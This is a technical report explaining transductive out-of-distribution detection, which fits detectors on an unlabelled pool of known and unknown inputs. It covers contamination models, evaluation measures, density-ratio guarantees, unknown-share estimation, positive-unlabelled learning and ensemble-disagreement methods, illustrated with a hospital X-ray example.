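# Transductive out-of-distribution detection: fitting a detector on an unlabelled test pool of known and unknown inputs

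## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image belongs to none of them, and neural networks often do this with high confidence. A detector used with the classifier flags such images for a person to check. Transductive methods fit the detector on a batch of the inputs that the classifier receives in use, without labels showing which ones are out-of-distribution.

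*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) gives the example of a hospital with too few doctors. One system diagnoses patients from X-rays in real time. A second system runs at the end of each week and searches for outbreaks of new disease variants. Each week the hospital refits the second system on X-rays that already have diagnoses and on that week's unlabelled X-rays, which may contain a disease that no doctor there has seen. Over the following week, experts examine the X-rays that the system flagged, while the same fitted system screens new patients for further cases. Once the experts have labelled the new images, the hospital adds them to the training data of both systems.

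The scheme relies on the new disease appearing more than once in a batch, as a contagious disease will, so it would not suit a search for one-off anomalies. Detection is also hard here because an X-ray of a new kind of pneumonia is still a frontal chest X-ray and differs from the familiar ones only in small details.

### Known and unknown inputs

A *known* input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An *unknown* input comes from some other distribution, most often because it belongs to a class that was absent from training. Technical papers call known inputs in-distribution (ID) and unknown inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) uses the plainer terms "known" and "unknown". Neighbouring fields use other terms, such as "nominal" and "novel" or "inlier" and "outlier", and much of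 the work on unlabelled test data is called semi-supervised novelty detection.

Unknown inputs that plainly differ from the known ones are *far OOD*, and those that closely resemble them, as in the hospital's problem, are *near OOD*. The usual examples come from two public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images are far OOD. To create near OOD inputs, researchers train on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and treat the other five as unknown.

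Most detectors give each input a number, its *score*, and flag the input when the score passes a *threshold*. In this report, a higher score means a more unknown input, though some papers run the scale the other way. Setting the threshold requires only known inputs. The hospital could set aside 1,000 X-rays of familiar diseases, score them, and place the threshold at the value that 50 of them exceed. The detector would then flag about 5% of later known inputs, and each of these mistakes is called a *false alarm*. Known inputs alone can't show how many unknown inputs will score below the threshold and be missed.

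### The pool as a mixture

The unlabelled batch is the *pool*. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, described it with a contamination model that later papers kept:

P_pool = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out

P_in is the distribution of known inputs and P_out is the distribution of unknown ones. The *unknown share*, π, is the probability that each input in the pool comes from P_out rather than P_in. If π is 0.05, a pool of 10,000 X-rays contains about 500 that show the new disease. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equation and calls the pool "wild" data.

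A method in this setting has a training set drawn from P_in and a pool drawn from the mixture. The labels marking each pool input as known or unknown are hidden, and π is usually hidden too. There is also no sample from P_out alone. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, identify the lack of a clean set of unknown inputs as the main difficulty in designing such methods.

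The pool is still informative, and Blanchard and colleagues explain why in terms of density. A single unknown input that lies where known inputs are common will pass for a known one. When many such inputs arrive together, they make the pool denser in that region than known inputs alone would. Suppose that a faint shadow appears on 1% of X-rays of familiar diseases and on every X-ray of a new one. A single X-ray with the shadow doesn't prove that the patient has the new disease. But a pool of 10,000 X-rays would contain about 100 with the shadow if all were of familiar diseases, and about 595 if 500 of them were of the new disease.

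The equation also assumes that the known part of the pool follows exactly the same distribution as the training set. If the hospital buys a new scanner, every X-ray changes a little, and the pool differs from the training set even in a week with no new disease. A detector that looks for differences between the two samples may detect the change caused by the scanner.

In experiments, researchers build the pool themselves, so they control π. Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR training images in half. They use one half as the labelled training set and mix the other with images from a different collection, so that unknown inputs make up between 5% and 100% of the pool. Du and colleagues follow the same procedure with a default of 10%, while Țifrea and colleagues use 50% in their main experiments. The task is generally easier when the unknown share is large, so a result at 50%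 is weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a hospital where one X-ray in a hundred shows something new.

### Transduction and induction

The statistician Vladimir Vapnik introduced the term "transductive" in the mid-1990s. In *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, Vapnik (2006) contrasts transductive inference with *inductive* inference, which uses the training data to estimate a function defined for every possible input and then applies that function to the cases at hand. *Transductive* inference uses the training data and a particular list of test inputs to find the labels of those inputs only. For example, an algorithm by Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston (1999), in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, predicts values at the given test points without first estimating the function that produces them.

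Vapnik argues that transduction is a smaller problem than induction. With ten test inputs and two classes, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings, and a method can compare them by how well they fit the training data and the layout of the test inputs. Induction has to choose among infinitely many functions over a continuous space. As evidence, Vapnik cites a drug-discovery competition in which a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin, reached 74.5% accuracy in its inductive form and 82.3% in its transductive form.

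The competition used one dataset with 634 test cases, and the training data contained labelled examples of both classes. In out-of-distribution detection, the unknown class has no labelled examples. The competition result therefore offers little guidance on how much a detector will gain, but it does show that the arrangement of the test inputs can help determine their labels.

Work on detection uses "transductive" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow, *strictly transductive* setting, the detector scores exactly the inputs in the pool. For example, *Deep Transductive Outlier Detection* (Klüttermann and Müller, 2025) trains a network on a clean set of normal data and the unlabelled test set, then scores that same test set. The wide sense also covers *held-out evaluation*, in which researchers fit the detector on the pool and test it on fresh inputs, usually from the same mixture. The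 hospital does both. On Friday evening it checks which of this week's X-rays show something new, and during the following week it applies the fitted detector to patients who were not in the pool.

Most experiments in this literature, including the main results of Țifrea et al., Katz-Samuels et al. and Du et al., test the detector on held-out inputs. These fresh inputs may differ from the pool in some respects. Choi et al. allow the proportion of unknown inputs to change. Katz-Samuels et al. also test a case they call non-stationary, in which the unknown inputs themselves change, as they would if the hospital fitted its detector during an outbreak of one disease and then met another.

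A detector may perform differently on the pool it was fitted on than on fresh inputs. During training, many methods push every pool input towards the label "unknown", including the known ones. A flexible network can memorise individual images, so it may wrongly flag a known image from the pool but not a fresh image of the same kind. Țifrea and colleagues tested their own method both ways on seven pairs of datasets. The average AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.95 in both evaluations. On the hardest pair it was 0.82 on fresh inputs and 0.80 on the pool. The choice of evaluation hardly matters for that method, but the method stops training early to avoid memorisation, and others may behave differently.

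### Four situations by available data

Detectors differ first in what data their developers have. In the simplest case, developers have only the training set of known inputs, so the score must come from that set, for instance from the classifier's confidence or from the uncertainty of several classifiers trained on the same images.

Developers can also add an *auxiliary dataset*, a separately collected set of outliers that they choose without seeing the test inputs. Outlier exposure, the best-known method of this type, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on those outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues object that the outliers may poorly match the unknown inputs that later turn up, and that somebody has to remove any examples of the known classes from the collection.

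The hospital has known data plus a pool. A pool builds up with almost no effort while a classifier is in use, and it contains the unknown inputs that matter, or at least others like them. However, the method must handle the known inputs mixed in among them. This difficulty would disappear if π were 1, because the pool would then contain only unknown inputs.

Finally, there may be a pool but no clean training sample. Klüttermann and Müller place here many early outlier detectors that did not separate training data from test data, such as nearest-neighbour methods and isolation forests. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat this as a separate task called outlier detection.

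Some popular detectors fit none of these descriptions, because their developers tuned them on labelled examples of the same unknown inputs that later appeared in the test. Țifrea and colleagues object that this violates the problem's premise that nobody can foresee the unknown inputs. They include several such detectors in their comparison and mark them as tuned this way.

### AUROC and FPR95

The results mostly use two measures. The first, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Suppose a detector scores 20 known and 20 unknown inputs as follows.

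| Score | Known inputs | Unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one unknown and one known input. The 17 unknown inputs at 0.9 outscore all 20 known inputs, which gives 340 pairs. The two at 0.3 outscore the ten known inputs at 0.2, which adds 20 pairs, and the one at 0.1 outscores none of them. The AUROC is 360/400, or 0.90.

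AUROC also shows the gap between far and near OOD. Țifrea and colleagues tested the Gram method, a detector that uses only known data and examines the network's internal features. Its AUROC was 1.00 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unknown, but 0.67 when five CIFAR-10 classes were known and the other five unknown. The AUROC of a plain ensemble of five classifiers fell less, from 0.92 to 0.80.

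AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 instead measures the false positive rate at a single threshold, where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on whether known or unknown inputs are the positive class, which varies between papers.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues, and later Du and colleagues, treat known inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, and report FPR95, the share of unknown inputs that it also accepts. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 19 of the 20 known inputs. The detector also accepts the three of the 20 unknown inputs that score below 0.5, so FPR95 is 15%.

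Țifrea and colleagues treat unknown inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unknown inputs, then report the share of known inputs that it still accepts. They call this share TNR@95, the true negative rate, and higher is better. In the example, the threshold has to drop to 0.25 to catch 19 of the 20 unknown inputs. At that threshold the detector also flags ten of the 20 known inputs, so TNR@95 is 0.50, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 50%.

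The same detector and scores can thus give a false positive rate "at 95%" of either 15% or 50%, depending on which class is treated as positive. The 15% is the share of unknown inputs missed, and the 50% is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged. Converting one into the other requires the scores, so tables from different papers can be merged only after checking which rate was fixed in each. AUROC avoids this problem because it is the same whichever class is positive, as long as the direction of the score is clear.

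Neither measure depends on π, but the experts' workload does. Suppose the detector in the example, with its threshold at 0.5, screens 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a new disease. At the same error rates, it would flag 85 of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. About 85% of the flagged X-rays would show no new disease, even though the detector's AUROC is 0.90. Some methods therefore limit the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are known.

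## Training a classifier to tell the training set from the pool

The simplest transductive method trains an ordinary two-class classifier to tell the training set from the pool. An input's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the input came from the pool. Scott and Blanchard (2009) proved in *Novelty detection* that, with enough data, this approach finds the best possible detector, whatever the unknown inputs look like. This holds even though many of the labels look unhelpful. If 500 of the hospital's 10,000 pool X-rays show a new disease, the other 9,500 are also labelled "pool", though they show the same diseases as the training set.

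### Why the mixed labels are enough

Write p_in, p_out and p_pool for the probability densities of known inputs, unknown inputs and the pool. Dividing the mixture equation by p_in gives

p_pool(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The classifier estimates the ratio of the pool's density to the training set's density at each input x. If the two sets are equally large and this ratio is r, the ideal classifier gives x a probability of r/(1 + r) of coming from the pool, which rises with r.

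By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most unknown inputs at a given false-alarm rate flags every input for which p_out/p_in exceeds some threshold. As long as π is above zero, p_pool/p_in rises exactly when p_out/p_in rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. The hospital can therefore rank X-rays by p_pool/p_in, which it can estimate, and set the threshold on known X-rays alone, without knowing π.

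Suppose that each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), unknown inputs follow N(2, 1), and π is 0.1. Then p_out/p_in equals e^(2x−2), and the pool ratio is

0.9 + 0.1 · e^(2x−2)

This is about 0.91 at x = 0, exactly 1 at x = 1 and about 6.4 at x = 3. Since it rises with x, the best detector flags large values of x. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645, and about 64% of unknown inputs lie above it. In a pool of 1,000, the detector would flag about 64 of the 100 unknown inputs and 45 of the 900 known ones.

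A smaller unknown share π doesn't change which detector is best, but it makes that detector much harder to find from a limited sample. If π were 0.01, the best threshold would still be 1.645 and would still catch 64% of unknown inputs. But the pool would be only 3% denser than the known distribution at that threshold, compared with 26% when π is 0.1.

Detectors fitted only on known inputs usually flag regions where p_in is low. In the example, such a detector would flag both tails, beyond −1.96 and 1.96, and catch about 52% of unknown inputs. If the unknown inputs instead followed N(0, 0.1), they would cluster around zero, where known inputs are most common, and the detector would catch almost none of them. The density-ratio detector would flag the strip between −0.063 and 0.063 and catch 47%, also with 5% false alarms. Blanchard and colleagues point out that flagging low-density regions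 is optimal only if the unknown inputs are spread evenly over the region that known inputs occupy, which would be unusual.

### Guarantees for finite samples

Nobody has the exact densities, so the practical question is how much an imperfect classifier loses. Say that a detector *passes* an input when it doesn't flag it. The *miss rate* is the share of unknown inputs that the detector passes. For any detector,

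share of pool passed = π · (miss rate) + (1 − π) · (1 − false-alarm rate)

The share of pool inputs that the detector passes is easy to measure, unlike the miss rate. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the detector can pass fewer pool inputs only by missing fewer unknown ones, so minimising the share passed also minimises the miss rate. This is the main idea of a theorem that Scott and Blanchard proved in 2009 and that Blanchard and colleagues extended to restricted families of detectors in 2010.

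The theorem also covers approximate solutions. Suppose that the false-alarm limit is α and that a detector exceeds it by at most ε. Suppose also that the share of the pool it passes is larger by L than the share passed by the best detector within the limit. Its miss rate then exceeds the best achievable one by at most

(L + (1 − π) · ε) / π

With L = 0.01, ε = 0.005 and π = 0.1, the excess is at most 14.5 percentage points. With π = 0.01, the same errors are spread over a tenth as many unknown inputs, so the bound rises to 150 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

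A second theorem says how quickly the errors shrink as the samples grow. Take m training inputs, n pool inputs and a family of detectors whose VC dimension is V. The VC dimension measures flexibility: it is the largest number of inputs that the family can split into flagged and passed in every possible way. The procedure considers only detectors whose false-alarm rate on the training set is at most α plus a small tolerance. From these it picks the one that passes the fewest pool inputs. Define

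ε_k = √((V log k − log δ) / k)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most c · ε_m, and the miss rate exceeds that of the family's best detector by at most c · (ε_m + ε_n) / π, where c is a constant. Blanchard and colleagues print ε_n in the false-alarm bound, but that rate is estimated on the m training inputs, so the term should be ε_m. The theorem also requires the best detector in the family to have a false-alarm rate of exactly α. Choosing at random between detectors can ensure this.

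P_out appears in neither bound, so both hold for any kind of unknown input. If the family grows at a suitable rate as the samples grow, the procedure approaches the best possible detector. But the bounds are too loose to use directly. With V = 10, δ = 0.05, π = 0.1 and 10,000 inputs in each set, the bound on the miss rate is 1.95 even if c is only 1, and a miss rate can't exceed 1. With a million inputs in each set, the bound is 0.24. Finding the exact minimiser is also computationally infeasible.

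Blanchard and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version, which estimates a smoothed density for the training set and another for the pool, then divides one by the other. They compared it with a detector that thresholds the density of known inputs alone. They also tried a hybrid that adds artificial points to the pool, spread evenly over the input space. These points make the classifier behave like the known-only detector when the pool contains no unknown inputs, but if the pool contains many, the unknown inputs should outweigh the artificial points.

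The table gives average ranks across 18 standard datasets, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. The hybrid shown adds half as many artificial points as there are pool inputs. The comparison also included two hybrids with other amounts of artificial data.

| Unknown share | Training set against pool | Known inputs only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.39 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 |
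| 0.2 | 3.83 | 3.28 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 4.28 | 3.00 |

Differences below 1.30 are not statistically significant, so the plain method significantly outperforms the known-only detector only when half the pool is unknown. When the pool had no unknown inputs, its AUROC was about 0.5, as expected for a classifier comparing two samples from the same distribution. The pools were small, and at π = 0.1 the smallest had fewer than ten unknown inputs, so the poor ranks at low shares may not carry over to larger pools, such as a hospital's 10,000 X-rays a week.

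The pool helped most on data with many features. On splice, a dataset with 60 features, the known-only detector's AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while the pool-based method reached 0.94 at π = 0.5 and 0.63 at π = 0.1. On a 13-feature heart-disease dataset with a small pool, the known-only detector scored 0.79, while the pool-based method scored 0.85 at π = 0.5 but 0.59 at π = 0.1.

### What is impossible without a pool

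In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a learner trained only on known inputs. They call detection *learnable* if a single algorithm approaches the best achievable error at the same guaranteed rate for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. They prove that if every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of detectors.

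Suppose the known inputs follow N(0, 1) and the unknown ones follow either N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1). The best detector at a 5% false-alarm rate flags the right tail in the first case and the left tail in the second, and catches 64% of the unknown inputs in each. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learner that sees only those data cannot tell which tail to flag. It can flag both tails at the same false-alarm rate and catch 52% in either case, but more training data will not close the gap to 64%.

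Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for the case where known and unknown inputs don't overlap. It applies to families of detectors with a finite VC dimension that can accept infinitely many different inputs and can flag any given input. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification but not here, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its points, and unknown inputs may lie in those gaps.

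Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for weaker conditions under which learning is possible. They let the amount of data needed depend on the distributions instead of requiring a single rate. Even then, non-overlap alone is not enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if a gap of known minimum width τ separates the two kinds of input, because the learner can then accept every input within τ of some training input and flag the rest. It is also learnable if the two kinds don't overlap and the density of either one is smooth enough. If the region of known inputs also has a bounded diameter, a single rate is possible in both cases.

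These conditions fit far OOD inputs better than near OOD ones. For example, X-rays of a new kind of pneumonia may not be clearly separated from familiar X-rays.

A pool removes the need for such conditions. If the unknown inputs follow N(2, 1), the pool has too many values on the right, and if they follow N(−2, 1), it has too many on the left. The bounds of Blanchard and colleagues hold for every P_out and need only a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is not enough without a pool. The two results concern learners with different data, so they don't conflict. Fang and colleagues also measure success by the overall error or the AUROC, while Blanchard and colleagues use the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

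The pool doesn't make overlapping known and unknown inputs separable, and the best detector in the example still misses 36% of unknown inputs. The guarantee also covers only unknown inputs like those in the pool. If next month's new disease differs from this week's, the hospital again faces the problem that Fang and colleagues describe.

### Estimating the unknown share

The method above works without π, but the hospital may still want to know how many patients have the new disease. The two samples don't always determine this number, however large they are.

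Suppose X-rays of familiar diseases never show a certain mark, but 500 of the 10,000 X-rays in the pool do. If 500 patients have the new disease and all of their X-rays show the mark, π is 0.05. If 1,000 patients have it, but half of their X-rays lack the mark and look exactly like those of familiar diseases, π is 0.1. Both cases give 500 marked and 9,500 ordinary X-rays. π could even be 1, with the whole pool coming from an unknown distribution that happens to resemble the known one.

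The ambiguity arises because P_out can itself be a mixture of P_in and another distribution. Blanchard and colleagues call P_out a *proper novelty distribution* if it is not such a mixture. Under that condition π has a unique value, the smallest share of unknown inputs consistent with the pool, which equals 1 minus the lowest value of p_pool/p_in.

Proper novelty can hold even when known and unknown inputs overlap. If the known inputs follow N(0, 1) and the unknown ones N(2, 1), the two overlap everywhere, but the ratio of unknown to known density, e^(2x−2), approaches zero far to the left. The pool ratio there approaches 0.9, which gives the correct π of 0.1. Proper novelty fails if the unknown inputs instead follow N(0, 2), with the same centre as the known ones but twice the standard deviation. Their density is never less than half that of the known inputs, so P_out is an equal mixture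 of P_in and some other distribution. The lowest pool ratio is then 0.95, and a pool with 10% unknown inputs from P_out is indistinguishable from one with 5% from that other distribution. The inputs rank the same under either reading, so the detector is unaffected.

Any detector provides a lower bound on the unknown share:

π ≥ 1 − (share of pool passed) / (share of known inputs passed)

In the example with N(2, 1), the threshold at 1.645 passes 89.1% of the pool and 95% of known inputs, so π is at least 0.062. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises this bound to 0.095, closer to the true 0.1, because almost all inputs below 0 are known. A threshold of −2 would in theory give 0.0999, but only about 23 of 1,000 known inputs would lie below it, so random variation would make the estimate unreliable. Blanchard and colleagues add error terms that account for this variation and prove that the resulting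 estimate converges to π as both samples grow.

They also prove that no useful upper bound on the share of unknown inputs holds for all distributions. For example, a new disease's X-rays might match those of familiar diseases in every way, except that they never show a feature found on one familiar X-ray in a billion. These X-rays would technically form a proper novelty distribution, but a pool made up entirely of them would look like a pool with none, so no test on 10,000 X-rays could rule out such a pool. Without further assumptions, the hospital can become confident that a pool contains unknown inputs, but not that it contains few.

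Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, used the same ratio in Best Bin Estimation, a practical method for neural networks. They train a classifier to score how familiar each input looks. For each cut-off score, they divide the share of the pool above it by the share of known inputs above it, and they take the smallest ratio as the estimate of 1 − π. The method works if the classifier isolates some group of inputs that are almost all known, even if it separates the rest badly.

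Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) give the method's error bound, which shrinks with the square root of each sample's size and grows as the isolated group gets smaller. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the method as its estimator.

In *open-set label shift*, a new class appears and the known classes also change in frequency. If pneumonia makes up 10% of the training set but 30% of the winter pool, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart will score ordinary pneumonia X-rays as suspicious. If the X-rays within each known class still look the same in both sets, the hospital can estimate each class's share of the pool separately and attribute the rest to unknown inputs. This requires a group of recognisable X-rays for every class, and the errors in the separate estimates add up.

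### Choosing a threshold for a target detection rate

So far the user has fixed the false-alarm rate and accepted the resulting miss rate. In a safety-critical setting, it may make more sense to require the detector to catch, say, 95% of unknown inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to set a threshold that meets such a target if the user knows π or an upper bound on it. The paper's example is classifying freshwater insects for a survey, where scientists may have a reasonable idea of how many specimens belong to species outside the training set.

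The procedure starts from any existing anomaly detector trained on known inputs. For each score t, let F_in(t) be the share of known inputs that score at most t, and let F_pool(t) be the same share for the pool. The mixture equation then gives the share for unknown inputs:

F_out(t) = (F_pool(t) − (1 − π) · F_in(t)) / π

To catch 95% of unknown inputs, the user sets the threshold at the largest observed score where the estimate of F_out is at most 0.05. In the Gaussian example, this threshold is 0.355. The detector then catches 95 of the 100 unknown inputs in a pool of 1,000, but it also flags about 325 of the 900 known ones.

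Liu and colleagues prove how much data this takes. Let q be the miss rate used to set the threshold, and let ε be an allowance for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ the true miss rate is at most q + ε, if both samples contain more than

½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is about 7,900 inputs per sample when π is 0.5, about 315,000 when π is 0.1 and about 35 million when π is 0.01. The guarantee holds however good or bad the underlying anomaly detector is. A bad detector simply produces more false alarms.

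Much smaller samples often suffice in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine-dimensional artificial data with a target detection rate of 98%. With 10,000 inputs per sample and π = 0.1, it detected 97.5% of unknown inputs on average. The theorem would have required about 860,000 inputs to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. When the unknown share was only π = 0.01, the average detection rate was 93% with 10,000 inputs and 71% with 100. On six standard real datasets, with a target of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and they were higher on images.

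If the user sets π too high, the guarantee still holds under a mild condition on the anomaly detector, but the threshold drops and false alarms rise. When Liu and colleagues overstated π by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to almost 34 points.

They believed that a tight upper bound on π could be estimated from the data, and hoped that somebody would find a way to do it. Blanchard and colleagues had proved eight years earlier that this is impossible without some assumption about the distributions. The guarantee therefore depends on outside knowledge, such as the scientists' estimate or a hand-checked sample of the pool.

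### Positive-unlabelled learning

Research on *positive-unlabelled learning* uses the same two samples, with the known inputs as the "positives" and the pool as the unlabelled set. It usually aims to minimise the total number of mistakes on the pool, counting misses and false alarms equally, so the best threshold depends on π. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.1, the best threshold is about 2.1, which catches 46 of the 100 unknown inputs and raises 16 false alarms. With π = 0.01, the threshold rises to 3.3 and the detector catches only about 10% of unknown inputs. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't show that a detector is useful when unknown inputs are rare.

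To train a classifier g, one needs its average loss, meaning the penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Write E_in, E_out and E_pool for averages over the three distributions, and ℓ(g, unknown) for the penalty when the correct answer is "unknown". The total loss is

(1 − π) · E_in[ℓ(g, known)] + π · E_out[ℓ(g, unknown)]

The training set provides the known part, and the mixture equation supplies the unknown part indirectly:

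π · E_out[ℓ(g, unknown)] = E_pool[ℓ(g, unknown)] − (1 − π) · E_in[ℓ(g, unknown)]

The method treats the whole pool as unknown, then subtracts the penalty that the pool's known inputs should have caused. With its threshold at 1.645, the detector passes 891 of the 1,000 pool inputs, and each one adds one penalty point. The detector passes 95% of known inputs, so it should pass about 855 of the 900 in the pool, which leaves 36 missed unknown inputs. The method needs π to make this correction, whereas the plain classifier does not need π.

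Garg and colleagues use π differently, in a training rule called Conditional Value Ignoring Risk. In each round, they rank the pool inputs by the current classifier's probability that each is unknown. They keep the fraction π with the highest probabilities, train the classifier to separate these from the known training inputs, and repeat. Their full algorithm alternates between this step and re-estimating π.

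### Why flexible networks fail

The theorems assume that the classifier can't fit its samples perfectly, but large neural networks can do so by memorising which set each image came from instead of learning how the two distributions differ.

The real difference between the training set and the pool can raise the classifier's accuracy only slightly above chance. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.1 and equally large sets, the ideal classifier guesses an input's origin correctly 53.4% of the time. If the unknown inputs were completely separate from the known ones, the figure would be 55%. A network that memorises every input scores 100% on the same data, so ordinary training keeps pushing it towards memorisation long after it has learned everything useful. By the end, every pool image has a score close to 1 and every training image a score close to 0. The known X-rays in the pool then score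 about as high as those of the new disease, so the ranking is useless for sorting the pool, which is what the hospital wanted. In the finite-sample theorem, this corresponds to a V so large that the bounds exceed 1.

The corrected loss of positive-unlabelled learning fails in a similar way. If a network flags every pool image and passes every training image, the pool term is 0 and the subtracted term is 1 − π. With π = 0.1, the estimated loss on unknown inputs is −0.9, though a real loss can't be negative. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) reports this failure in a small network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The loss on the training data fell below zero, while the loss on new digits stopped improving and ended higher than for a network trained on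 only 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits.

Their remedy, known as nnPU, replaces the estimated loss on unknown inputs with zero whenever it is negative. In practice, when the estimate is negative on a small batch, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorisation. This stopped the overfitting on four datasets of images, text and other data, each with 1,000 labelled positives. nnPU also beat ordinary training with a limited number of labelled negatives on three of the datasets and did about as well on the fourth. However, the negatives, which correspond to unknown inputs, made up 50% to 60% of the data in all four. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a non-negative loss for less balanced cases, in which some known inputs in the pool are also hard to tell from unknown ones.

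nnPU still needs π, and Kiryo and colleagues tested what happens when the value is wrong. They gave the algorithm a known share, 1 − π, that was up to 20% too low or too high. On handwritten digits any error made the results worse, and values that were too low did more damage. On CIFAR-10 the best results came from a value 20% too high, perhaps because it strengthened the protection against overfitting. Such errors matter more when unknown inputs are rare. If the true known share is 0.9, an estimate 10% too high is 0.99, and the algorithm will assume that 1% of the pool is unknown instead of 10%. Early stopping, which Țifrea and colleagues use against memorisation, needs no value for π.

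## Ensembles made to disagree on unknown inputs

A network trained only to tell the training set from the pool doesn't use the class labels. The hospital's old X-rays come with diagnoses, and several classifiers trained on those diagnoses should agree on an X-ray of a familiar disease. If further training pushes each classifier towards a different answer on the pool, they may end up disagreeing only on the X-rays that are unlike any in the training set.

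Ordinary ensembles also rely on differences between classifiers. Their members are trained on the same labelled images but start from different random weights, and the ensemble flags inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain. In practice the members end up very similar, so they often agree on an unknown image that resembles the known ones. In *Learn what you can't learn* (2020), Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang used the pool to make the members differ. They first called the method RETO and renamed it Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement (ERD) when they revised the paper in 2022.

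### The predecessor: two output layers pulled apart

Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, had tried a similar idea a year earlier. Their method, MCD, uses one image network with two output layers, each of which gives its own probabilities, p₁ and p₂, for the known classes. Both layers first learn to classify the training set. The network then trains for ten more epochs (passes through the data) on the training set and the pool together. It keeps learning the training labels, while an extra term in the loss rewards it for making the two layers differ on the pool. The difference is

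d(x) = H(p₁(x)) − H(p₂(x))

where H is entropy. Entropy is zero when a layer is certain of one class, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when the layer gives all K classes the same probability. Raising d therefore pushes the first layer towards complete uncertainty and the second towards certainty. The training labels resist this push on known inputs, but nothing resists it on unknown ones. The extra term switches off once d averages more than 1.2 over the pool inputs in a batch, which limits overfitting. An input's final score is the sum of the absolute differences between p₁ and p₂ over all classes.

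Yu and Aizawa took their known images from CIFAR-10 or from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and their unknown images from other collections of objects and scenes. The pool contained about equal numbers of known and unknown images, and the detector scored the pool itself. AUROC was at least 0.996 for every pair of datasets. However, these unknown images were far OOD. Yu and Aizawa also set aside 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images to tune the method and decide when to stop training, which required labels that a hospital looking for a new disease does not have.

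In later tests, MCD did much worse without labelled outliers for choosing the model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *STEP* (2021), retrained MCD with only 250 labelled known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and shrunken photographs of scenes as the unknown, its average AUROC was 0.98 when they chose the model using labelled outliers. When they used MCD's own loss instead, the average was 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.24 between runs. Tuning on labelled outliers of one kind also made MCD worse at detecting another kind.

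Near OOD inputs were harder still. Țifrea and colleagues tested MCD on a pool of 1,000 images, with five CIFAR-10 classes known and the other five unknown. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for a plain ensemble trained without the pool. The two output layers disagreed too little on the unknown images to distinguish them from the known ones, even when labelled unknown images were used to choose when to stop training.

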